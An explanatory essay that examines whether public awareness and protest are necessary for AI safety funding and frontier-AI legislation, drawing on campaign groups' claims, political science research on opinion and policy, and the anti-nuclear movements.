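# Public awareness and activism as preconditions for AI safety research funding and legislation

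## What does it mean to call public concern a precondition?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect and limit dangerous behaviour or abilities. Companies, charities and some governments fund it. Many of its supporters also want laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many campaigners and some scientists believe that neither the funding nor the laws will reach the necessary scale until large numbers of ordinary people are worried and organised.

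Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told Goldberg (2026), a writer for the University of Toronto, that the public must understand the dangers of AI in order to put "counter pressure on our politicians". ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, makes a stronger claim. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that awareness of the extinction risk has to be "pervasive throughout society" before governments will accept the downsides of a ban. They call this "fully necessary" and name basic awareness as the main bottleneck. PauseAI, a volunteer movement with groups in more than 15 countries, wants a treaty to halt frontier AI development. Its organisers da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for such a treaty in *Existential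 AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The first is a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing.

The founders of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about extinction risks, apply the same reasoning to funding. They predicted in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* that wider awareness would bring a large increase in talent, funding and institutes. The group's director, Otto Barten, has also called low awareness a major reason bills such as California's SB 1047 fail.

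Most of these organisations exist to raise awareness, and several of the texts are appeals for donations. The claim could still be true, but this is a reason to be exact about what it means.

### Four things that "the public cares" can mean

Suppose a voter named Ruth has read that some AI researchers fear losing control of future systems, and she could explain the worry to a neighbour in a sentence or two. She has awareness of the issue. She also has concern, because when a pollster asks whether it worries her, she answers "very much". But at the next election she votes on grocery prices and health insurance and doesn't think about AI. The issue has no salience for her, where salience means how high an issue ranks among everything a person cares about, especially when voting. Nor has she mobilised, which would mean acting on her concern by, for example, signing a petition, writing to her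 representative, marching or donating. A poll would count Ruth as worried, but she has done nothing that would bring her to her representative's attention.

The four are also measured differently. For awareness, the Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts anyone who mentions AI as aware. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) reports a rise from 7% in December 2022 to 34%, from a sample of 300, and warns that the 34% means little by itself. The question is also strict, since someone who knows about the worry over AI could answer "nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change" and be counted as unaware.

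*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in its five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. This gap between concern and salience matters because, according to earlier research cited in the paper, officials and organised interests mostly settle the issues that voters rank low.

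Mobilisation usually needs someone to organise it. Activism is organised public effort to change policy, from petitions and open letters to street protest. The main alternative explanation for new laws is insider advocacy, which seeks influence through briefings, testimony, drafting and lobbying, without a public campaign. The head of the French think tank CeSIA, who does this kind of work, describes four stages for policymakers in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026): being aware of the problem, being convinced by it, pushing for action, and pushing even at some personal sacrifice. On this account, persuading policymakers and getting voters to punish inaction are two mostly independent processes, so a minister can reach the last stage while voters stay where Ruth is.

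### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

A precondition, in the literal sense, is something an outcome would not happen without. Miotti and colleagues mean the word that way, at least for a ban on superintelligence. In the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a ControlAI writer fully agreed that nothing short of "a strong public movement" pressing governments to regulate could work.

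Hardly anyone claims that public concern is sufficient, so that action will follow once people are worried. ControlAI comes nearest, reporting that one honest conversation is often enough to bring someone on board. But Miotti and colleagues put their own chance of winning a ban at about 10% with a yearly budget of $50 million and about 30% with $500 million. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives a stronger reason to doubt that concern is sufficient. It states that most people already want AI slowed down, and attributes the lack of a pause largely to the race between companies and between countries. If that is right, majority support in polls has not been enough to bring about a pause.

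A weaker reading is that public concern makes funding and legislation more likely. Campaigners switch between this claim and the claim that public concern is necessary, sometimes within a sentence. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that public pressure "increases the likelihood" of useful laws and "might be the only way" for humanity to avoid extinction. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

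To see how far apart the readings are, suppose a bill has a 60% chance of becoming law if there are protests and a 20% chance if there are none. The counterfactual effect of the protests, meaning the difference they make to the bill's chance of passing, is 40 percentage points, which is huge by the standards of politics. Yet the protests are not necessary, since the bill could pass without them, and not sufficient, since it could fail with them. They would be strictly necessary only if the 20% were 0%, and strictly sufficient only if the 60% were 100%.

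The same numbers show how easily a campaign can take too much credit. If 100 legislatures were in this position, all with protests, sixty would pass the bill, and protesters in all sixty would celebrate. But about twenty of those bills would have passed without protests, assuming the protests never sank a bill that would otherwise have passed. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same bill, since the protests either happened or did not, so researchers have to estimate the missing number by comparison with other cases.

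Anyone who calls public concern a precondition also needs to say what it is a precondition for. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up economic and military advantages, and plausibly none would do so without strong pressure from voters. It is much less plausible that a reporting rule for AI companies or a research grant needs such pressure. ControlAI's claim could therefore be correct about a ban without implying anything about grants.

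### From campaign to enforcement

The causal chain behind the claim has seven stages, starting with a campaign. The campaign wins media attention, and the coverage makes more people aware of the risk and worried about it. For some of them the issue becomes salient. Politicians notice and put it on the agenda, the list of things lawmakers are dealing with. They pass a law or approve a budget, and officials then enforce the law or spend the money. Any of the six links between these stages can fail. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, a campaign would lead to enforcement or spending only about 26% of the time.

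Coverage may not change opinion. Miotti and colleagues expect that an average person must see a message at least seven to ten times just to remember it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings about extinction, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. In Ruth's case, and apparently in most people's, having an opinion on an issue does not make it salient.

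Public attention to an issue may not put it on the policy agenda, or the issue may get there in a different form. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Schiff of public attention to AI on social media. That attention influenced what policymakers focused on when people were discussing AI's economic aspects, but not when they were discussing ethics. Framing, the choice of which harm or value a message puts first, can therefore determine whether a public concern gets policymakers' attention.

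An issue can reach the political agenda, a step political scientists call agenda-setting, without becoming law. Signé separates an "agenda window", in which a problem meets a proposal, from a later "decision window", in which vetoes, party numbers and bargaining matter. SB 1047 failed in the decision window when California's governor vetoed it after the legislature passed it in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Barten's explanation, unless low awareness meant the governor risked little by vetoing the bill. Even a law that passes may do little. The head of CeSIA thinks it entirely plausible that the EU's AI Act will lead to no meaningful penalties, even for companies that plainly break it, unless the issue becomes more salient.

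Da Rui and Fournes think the main difficulty is getting politicians to act on what they already believe. They describe a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, more or less believes it and does nothing, because no constituent has ever written to her about AI. The scene is imaginary, but they report that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them at a Brussels conference and asked for more public support. This is one anecdote from people raising money to build that support, and politicians have other reasons for giving such an answer. But it does illustrate a real disagreement between the two campaigns. ControlAI treats ignorance as the main obstacle, while PauseAI thinks an informed politician with nothing to gain won't act.

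Research funding can require far fewer steps than legislation. Hinton told Goldberg that philanthropists fund most AI safety work. A philanthropist can read a paper and write a cheque without involving voters, newspapers or a committee. Even a government research agency can often move money within an existing budget. Funding can therefore bypass public opinion in more ways than legislation can, so evidence about one does not apply to the other.

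### How issues reach government

Political scientists have three standard accounts of why governments take up some problems and ignore others, and each gives public concern a different job.

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the first in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, policy ideas that specialists develop, and politics. When a "policy window" occasionally opens, "policy entrepreneurs", who have invested time and money in a proposal, can join the streams before it closes. Public concern enters mainly through politics, as part of what Kingdon called the national mood. *National Mood* quotes the definition: "a rather large number of people" in the country are thinking "along common lines". On this account, a new law needs both a concerned public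 and a workable bill. The framework's weakness is that it is loose. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge criticism that researchers share its vocabulary without sharing definitions, and one can describe almost any new law after the fact as streams coming together.

Anthony Downs was more interested in how attention dies. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed an "issue-attention cycle", which Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, set out in five stages:

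1. The problem exists but the public pays little attention.
2. People discover it with alarm, and with enthusiasm for solving it.
3. They realise what real progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The issue fades from the centre of attention, often largely unsolved.

A campaign's effects can last beyond a few good years, because agencies outlive the public alarm that led to their creation. Peters and Hogwood studied 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. This activity came in waves, which peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. In the policy areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The data are coarse, since they are counted by decade and a reorganisation can leave policy unchanged. Some of the peaks, such as defence in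 the 1940s, also had nothing to do with campaigning.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observe that most policy hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In quiet times a small community of specialists and interest groups runs each policy area, and where a single interest dominates, they call it a "policy monopoly". The monopoly depends on a favourable public image, as civilian nuclear power once depended on an image of progress and expertise. When the image changes, outsiders get involved and Congress or the president takes over. Their example in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006) is crime in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three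 measures were so closely linked that Baumgartner and colleagues decline to name any of them as the primary cause.

They also use the word "precondition", and more carefully than the campaigners do. They write that access to the agenda is a precondition for major bursts of change but does not guarantee them. For AI, this claim is limited in two ways. First, it applies only to large changes. Specialists make small adjustments out of sight all the time, and a modest research programme could easily be one of those. Second, it requires only that an issue be on the agenda. Public concern can put it there, but so can a president, a war or a determined committee chair.

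### Focusing events and risk awareness moments

Public and political attention to a risk often jumps after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event such as an accident. Such an event doesn't automatically open a policy window. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland showing that the result depends on the policy area and on who is already organised in it; clear causes and harms also help. Da Rui and Fournes base their case for funding PauseAI now on much the same point, that a movement has to exist before the event that would make it powerful.

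Even shocking events only sometimes lead to policy change. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) links the study's exposure in 1972 to the National Research Act of 1974 and the ethics boards that now review research on people. The suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory had produced no significant policy change when AI Impacts compiled its list.

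Writers on AI governance use a related term, the "risk awareness moment", for the point after which the people who matter for a given measure are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. A book, a film or a steady run of alarming research results could bring one about without any accident, and the change could be gradual. The people who matter don't have to include the public. For a safety agreement between AI companies, they might be a handful of executives.

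If a risk awareness moment is defined as the point at which drastic action becomes possible, then drastic action can never come without one, and no evidence could show otherwise. Testing whether public concern is a precondition for action requires measuring the two separately.

### Sorting the cases

The simplest test of whether public concern is a precondition for action is to sort past risks into four groups by whether there was substantial public concern and whether action followed.

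| | Action followed | No action followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Public concern** | Fits all three readings, but does not show that concern was the cause | Counts against sufficiency |
| **Little public concern** | Counts against necessity | Fits all three readings, but is weak evidence for any |

The cases campaigners naturally cite, in which people marched and a law followed, can't distinguish between the readings of "precondition", because the law might have passed anyway. The informative cases are those in which people marched and no law followed, or a law passed without public pressure. One clear example of a government acting on a serious risk while the public paid no attention is enough to show that public concern isn't strictly necessary for that kind of action.

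Sorting the cases takes judgement. The concern has to come before the action. The United States set up its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, so the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cannot be the reason. A case can also change rows depending on whether "concern" means Ruth's answer to the pollster or something that affects votes. Cases can change columns over time. The laboratory-leak suspicion looked like concern without action in 2023, but in May 2025 President Trump signed an order restricting federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly.

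The weaker reading is that public concern makes action more likely. Individual counterexamples can't refute this, so testing it means comparing how often action follows with and without concern. If action followed in 12 of 20 cases with concern and in 4 of 20 without, the rates would be 60% and 20%, the same as in the protest example. The 40-point gap would not necessarily be the effect of concern, because people tend to worry more about risks that are worse or more visible, and governments have their own reasons to act on those risks.

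## How often do laws follow public opinion and protest?

Political scientists have often studied whether laws follow public opinion and protest. Some compare opinion polls with what the government did later, and others compare the number of protests each year with the number of laws passed. Their findings range from a strong link to none, and much of the disagreement comes from which issues they studied.

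### Polls and the policies that followed

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. Comparing changes avoids mistaking support that a policy created for support that led to it. For example, people may support a forty-year-old pension scheme because they are used to it. Opinion and policy often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they were cautious about assuming that this held throughout American politics.

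The sociologist Paul Burstein reached a similar conclusion in 2003, after coding the results of studies in major journals. He found that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy, especially on salient issues. The effect remained strong when researchers took account of interest groups, parties and elites. On this evidence, a representative can safely ignore voters' worries about AI as long as those voters choose candidates based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

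Two decades later, Burstein was much less sure. His synthesis *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) covers articles published in 68 journals between 2000 and 2020 that estimated the effects of both public opinion and advocacy by interest groups, movement organisations and similar bodies. The most common finding was that neither influenced policy. Burstein doubts that anyone can say how far this result generalises, because researchers showed almost no interest in whether the issues they picked were typical. He thinks better measures of opinion and advocacy might reveal substantial effects, while a more representative set of issues might confirm that the effects are small. Studies with few cases can also miss a real effect, so failing to detect influence does not show that there was none.

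### The dispute over Gilens and Page

The best-known evidence against public influence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). The paper concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence of their own, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none. It used polls that Martin Gilens had collected on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens estimated support among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. Three decades earlier, Benjamin Page had found that opinion and policy moved together.

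Someone at the 90th income percentile is far from most people's idea of an elite. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, notes that a family at that level earned just over $155,000 in 2022, and gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Such families also wanted much the same things as families in the middle, with a correlation of 0.94 (out of a maximum of 1) between the two groups' levels of support across the proposals. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the rich and the middle agreed more than 90% of the time. When they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time.

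Because the groups agree so often, most of the data can't show whose views officials are following. Gilens therefore separately analyzed the proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points, which left 723 for comparing the poor with the rich. In that comparison, support among the poor had no relation to adoption, while support among the rich still did. Enns argues that restricting the data this way can produce such a result even when both groups have influence. An invented example with four kinds of proposal shows the problem.

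| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich like it more, A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Rich like it more, B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poor like it more, C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Poor like it more, D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Support among the poor appears to make no difference, since the average chance of adoption is 40% whether their support is 30%, 50% or 70%. As support among the rich rises from 30% to 50% to 70%, the chance rises from 30% to 40% to 50%. A government that follows only the rich would produce exactly these numbers, and so would one that gives both groups equal weight, if proposals A and B had a ten-point head start for some other reason, such as business backing. The chance of adoption rises with support among the poor between A and B and between C and D, but this pattern vanishes when all four proposals are pooled, an example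 of Simpson's paradox.

Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which the poor and the rich had equal influence. Gilens's method still estimated an effect of about zero for the poor and one three times too large for the rich. Correcting for the paradox doesn't show that officials listen to the poor, because the corrected method also estimated that the poor had influence when Enns simulated a government that ignored them completely. The two groups' opinions are too similar for these data to separate their influence.

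The effect of the public as a whole is easier to estimate, because interest groups often want different things from the public. In Enns's model, going from the least to the most popular proposal multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22, holding the positions of interest groups constant. The same calculation gives about 11 for business groups and about 3 for mass-membership groups, which are the most like the organisations that campaigners build. The gap between the public and business is within the margin of error, and Enns acknowledges that the model may not be correct.

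The same data suggest that legislation in general does not strictly require public support. For proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did, Enns's curve implies about a one-in-five chance of adoption even with no support among the rich. That figure is an extrapolation, since every proposal had at least some support among them, but governments evidently adopt some policies that few people want.

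### Issues that pollsters miss

All of this work starts from poll questions. In *Democracy's Denominator*, Barabas (2016) instead started with hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, then looked for opinion data on them. Opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did. Barabas then reexamined published studies and confirmed that the answer depended on whether researchers began with surveys or with the agenda.

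Researchers can correctly report different rates of agreement between laws and public opinion because they count different issues. Suppose a legislature decides 100 questions in a year. Pollsters ask about 20 of them, mostly ones already in the news, and the decision matches what the majority wants on 14. Hardly anyone follows the other 80, and the decision matches what a majority would have said on 40 of those. A researcher who starts with the polls will report a 70% match. One who starts with the full agenda, and can find out what people would have said about every question, will report 54%, barely better than chance.

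Studies disagree about whether policy follows public opinion more closely on salient issues. Page and Shapiro, and Burstein in 2003, found the closest agreement between opinion and policy on these issues. But Barabas found that opinion and policy were negatively related on highly salient issues that attracted media attention. One possible reason is that an issue stays in the news when most people want a change and the parties cannot agree to make it. If so, heavy coverage is partly a sign of deadlock, and a campaign that makes an issue well known could also make it partisan.

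Barabas also found that surveys often do not ask about the specific options lawmakers are considering. For example, someone who tells a pollster that they worry about losing control of AI has not said whether the law should require companies to publish their test results.

The link between public priorities and the congressional agenda looks stronger. According to *Who Leads?*, a study of legislators and the public on social media, earlier work by Jones and Baumgartner found that changes in what Americans named as the country's most important problem closely tracked changes in the share of congressional hearings on the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade. But a recession would change both at once, so the correlation alone doesn't show that Congress was following the public.

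### Protest and American environmental laws

Protest might push legislators directly, or it might change public opinion and affect them that way. Jon Agnone, a sociologist at the University of Washington, proposed in 2007 that it also makes legislators take notice of opinion that already exists. He called this amplification. A simplified version of the model is:

laws = a + (b × protest) + (c × opinion) + d × (protest × opinion)

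Here b is the effect of protest alone, c the effect of public opinion alone, and d how much each strengthens the other's effect. If b and c were zero and d were positive, protest and public concern would have an effect only when they occurred together.

Agnone tested whether protest and public opinion affected the passage of US federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1998, using protests reported in *The New York Times*. According to *Where does our power originate*, a Grist article by an environmental advocate, each protest raised the likelihood of a pro-environmental law by 1.2%, and a moderate amount of protest raised the annual rate of adoption by 9.5%. Opinion mattered less than protest, but the two together had a much larger effect than either alone. Lobbying and other work inside institutions had limited impact.

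The size of the effect is less certain than those decimals suggest. In 2004, Agnone presented an earlier version of the study, covering 406 laws from 1960 to 1994. A University of Washington news release on that version put the effect of each protest at 2.2%, nearly twice the later estimate. Even at 2.2%, protest mattered less than party control and election timing. A bill had a 75% better chance when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and a more than 200% better chance in an election year. Agnone attributed the election-year effect to politicians seeking votes. Another explanation is that Congress tends to hold more hearings in the first year of its two-year term and pass more bills in the second.

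That point about the calendar comes from *Where and How Do Movements Matter?* by Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, a paper that weakens the case Agnone had previously made for protest. For each year from 1961 to 1990, they counted environmental laws and congressional hearings on the environment. They compared these counts with the number of active national environmental organisations and with 482 movement events from *The New York Times*, which they sorted into protests and "insider" activities such as lawsuits and press conferences. They also took account of public opinion, media coverage, air pollution, party control and election years.

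A larger number of organisations consistently predicted more hearings. Protest and insider activity also predicted more hearings in the simpler models, but the effect of protest disappeared once the researchers controlled for the previous year's hearings. With the same control, protest, insider activity and the number of organisations had no direct effect on the passage of laws. More hearings in one year did predict more laws in the next. The published version, *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy* (2010), reports a direct effect on laws only when protest and insider activity were both high.

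Protest may still have an indirect effect. If protest leads to hearings and hearings lead to laws, then holding hearings constant removes the part of protest's effect that runs through them. Johnson and his co-authors suggest this themselves. The statistical evidence is weak either way, because there are only thirty yearly observations for as many as ten explanatory variables. A small change in the model can easily change the result, which may be why Agnone's results differ so much from those he later published with colleagues.

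Other research has found the same pattern of influence on hearings but not on laws. In a 2009 study of the same thirty years, Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule also found that environmental protest led to more hearings but had little effect on final outcomes. That fits Signé's distinction between the agenda window and the later decision window. Johnson and colleagues cite similar results for women's suffrage in the American states, where the movement got bills onto legislative agendas but had a minimal effect on whether they passed.

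A later analysis had far more observations, following over 12,000 individual environmental bills between 1973 and 1996. Bills became law faster when there were more environmental lobbying organisations and when the sponsor's voting record was close to the middle of Congress. Protest by the sponsor's constituents had no effect on speed. This is nearly the reverse of Agnone's result, although a test based on a sponsor's constituents could miss the effect of a national demonstration on everyone in Congress.

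Together, the environmental studies give no good reason to favour either protest or insider advocacy over the other. Organisations are the most dependable factor, and they can do both. The Townsend Plan, an American movement for old-age pensions, illustrates the problem of having mass support without effective insider advocacy. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) recounts that the movement gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934 but could not present coherent testimony in Congress. Its lobbyists were short of staff and often at odds with the leaders who recruited members.

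### Vietnam, Belgium and the movements that nobody studies

In a 2002 paper, Doug McAdam and Yang Su studied protest against the Vietnam War and votes in Congress between 1965 and 1973. The Climate Emergency Fund, which gives money to disruptive climate protest, summarises their findings in its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest*. Large demonstrations led to more votes on the war, but either did not affect whether Congress voted for peace or made it less likely. Disruptive protests, many of which involved violence or property damage, made pro-peace votes more likely but seemed to slow the pace of voting. The Fund takes this as evidence that movements must exert power more directly to win. Amenta and colleagues describe the anti-war movement's overall influence as marginal, and report McAdam and Su's explanation that it could not threaten elites and persuade the public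 at the same time.

Belgium is a partial exception to the rule that protest affects what politicians discuss but not what they pass. According to the Fund's review, Stefaan Walgrave and Rens Vliegenthart found that each additional non-violent demonstration between 1993 and 2000 was associated with a 0.8% increase in how often ministers discussed the issue and a 1% increase in laws on it. Governing parties in a parliamentary system usually control the legislature, so an issue that reaches ministers may be closer to becoming law than one that reaches a congressional committee. This explanation is a guess, but it gives a reason not to assume that American results apply to Europe.

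Amenta and colleagues collected 45 articles published in leading journals between 2001 and 2009, covering 54 cases of a movement trying to influence the state. They judged the influence strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in three and negative in one. Seventy per cent of the cases showed at least moderate influence. The Fund's review cites these results as evidence of a "clear and consistent positive impact of protests". But the articles measured movements in several ways, including membership and the number of organisations, so a positive result is often not evidence about protest itself.

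The choice of movements matters more. Thirty-one of the 54 cases involved labour, Black civil rights, feminism, nativism or environmentalism, which were among the most prominent American movements of the twentieth century. Influence was weak or absent in only 3 of the 24 cases involving the three most covered movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), but it was weak, absent or negative in 13 of the other 30. Scholars rarely write about movements that dissolve after a few meetings, so a new campaign that estimates its odds from this literature is comparing itself with movements that survived.

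Nearly all the positive effects also depended on circumstances, such as having allies in power. Amenta and colleagues note that movements have particular difficulty influencing military matters and policies that put large political or material resources at stake. Frontier AI plausibly involves both, so the average success of past movements probably overstates the chances of a movement focused on AI, though this doesn't show that such a movement can't succeed.

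### Rain on the day of the protest

An event such as an oil spill can lead to both protests and legislation. To separate the effect of the protests from the effect of the event itself, some economists have used rain on the day of a rally, which lowers turnout but should have nothing to do with local politics. If two places were equally likely to have rain and only one stayed dry, later differences between them plausibly come from the difference in turnout.

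Andreas Madestam and colleagues applied this method to the 2009 protests of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. The Fund's review reports that larger protests led to a 45% increase in the number of Tea Party supporters at county level and a 25% increase in opposition to raising taxes on the wealthy. US representatives whose districts had larger protests voted significantly more conservatively in 2009 and 2010. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between protests and laws. But the shift in votes did not stop Congress from passing the Affordable Care Act, one of the movement's main targets, in March 2010.

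Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy used the weather on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, to estimate the effect of the day's events. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) summarises their result as a long-run increase in support for environmental protection, but only among people who were of school age at the time. That suggests little or no immediate effect on adults. If the result is typical, a campaign could affect politics twenty years later but do almost nothing for a bill now before a committee.

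The weather method estimates what a bigger crowd adds to a rally that was going to happen anyway, not the effect of having a movement at all. Because it compares one place with another, it also misses any effect a protest has on the whole country through national news. Both studies concern famous events, so the selection problem applies to them too.

Gethin and Pons addressed selection bias by taking every major American movement they could identify from a database of about 110,000 protests and other political events between 2017 and 2022. They found 14 with survey data on the relevant topic, including the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, the climate strikes and Black Lives Matter. For each, they tracked tweets, Google searches and survey answers before and after the movement began. They also checked whether opinion changed more in counties where more people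 had protested. One of their surveys had about 1,000 respondents a day for a year and a half, so they could see whether a change had started before the first march.

Online interest jumped when a movement began and returned to its usual level within two weeks. Nearly every movement had close to zero effect on policy views and voting intentions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. The exception was Black Lives Matter after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, when views on racial discrimination moved in a liberal direction and stayed there. Even that result weakened under some versions of the analysis, and comparing counties could not fully separate the effect of the protests from that of the killing itself. Size does not explain the exception, since the first Women's March drew over 4 million people within two weeks and had no lasting effect on opinion. Gethin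 and Pons suggest that exceptional national media coverage may explain why Black Lives Matter was different.

This is the most discouraging result in the literature for anyone who expects marches to make the public care about AI. However, Gethin and Pons measured public opinion, not what legislators did, so protest could still lead to laws in other ways. According to Agnone, protest can work without changing anyone's mind if enough people already agree with the protesters. In an experiment by Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave, which the Fund's review also describes, Belgian politicians read invented news stories about protests and moved their positions closer to the protesters'. Large crowds with a united message had the most effect. The Fund counts this in favour of protest, but it also advises caution about experiments that use hypothetical protests, chiefly those that found a backlash.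 The same caution applies equally here, because a politician who agrees with protesters in a survey has not yet had to vote against a party leader or a large employer.

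## Did anti-nuclear movements change weapons and energy policy?

Governments have declassified many of the memos and minutes in which Cold War officials discussed anti-nuclear protesters. These records are better evidence of why a president signed a treaty than counts of protests and laws, which can show only that the two rise together. The nuclear danger was also somewhat like the one AI campaigners describe, in that it was catastrophic, technical and usually invisible.

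### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the fear that spread over the next few years. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, appeared in wheat and milk in 1959. That year 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. The most important campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), started in 1957 with full-scale newspaper advertising and later held rallies.

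The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, and the United States followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

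There is good evidence that public pressure mattered. President Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban in 1956, citing "the rising concern of people everywhere" about radiation, according to the History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. President Kennedy used SANE's co-chair, Norman Cousins, as a go-between with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and Cousins helped write the speech that revived the talks in June 1963. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling deserved most of the credit for pushing the president towards the test-ban treaty. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, points out that leaders rarely credit protesters, especially on national security, so Wiesner's testimony carries more weight than most, though he favoured a ban himself.

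But Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty. Burr and Montford (2003) published 65 declassified documents on the negotiations in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop or isolate China, which was close to building a bomb. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides more eager for an agreement. Washington also worried about foreign opinion. In 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that failing to pursue arms control could lose the United States allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain.

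Public pressure explains even less about the treaty's terms. A ban on all tests required a way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to inspect Soviet territory, at first 20 times a year and eventually perhaps as few as five, while Khrushchev would consider two or three inspections. The negotiators couldn't agree, so they left underground testing out of the treaty.

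American opinion would also have allowed a different outcome, since Kennedy could have claimed public support for either a ban or continued testing. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reports that shortly before the final talks, 47% supported a ban outright and another 26% supported one with conditions such as inspection. Yet 82% approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviets did.

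The movement ended once the fallout stopped. By 1965 only 16% of Americans named war as the most urgent problem. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after 25 turned up in 1964. Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the moratorium covered nearly three of the earlier years. But testing plainly continued, and the treaty had dealt only with the fallout that people could find in their milk.

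### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan took office the next year with plans for a large nuclear build-up, and some officials talked openly about winning a nuclear war. Forsberg's proposal became a mass movement. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes a rally of nearly a million people in New York in June 1982 and petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures. About a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze that autumn. It was on the ballot in ten states, and voters in nine approved it.

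Voters who supported the freeze did not always vote for politicians who supported it. Maar records in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that an early freeze measure in western Massachusetts passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried on the same day in 1980. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was non-binding and left the United States and the Soviet Union to decide when and how to freeze. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the resolution, Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the two countries never negotiated a freeze.

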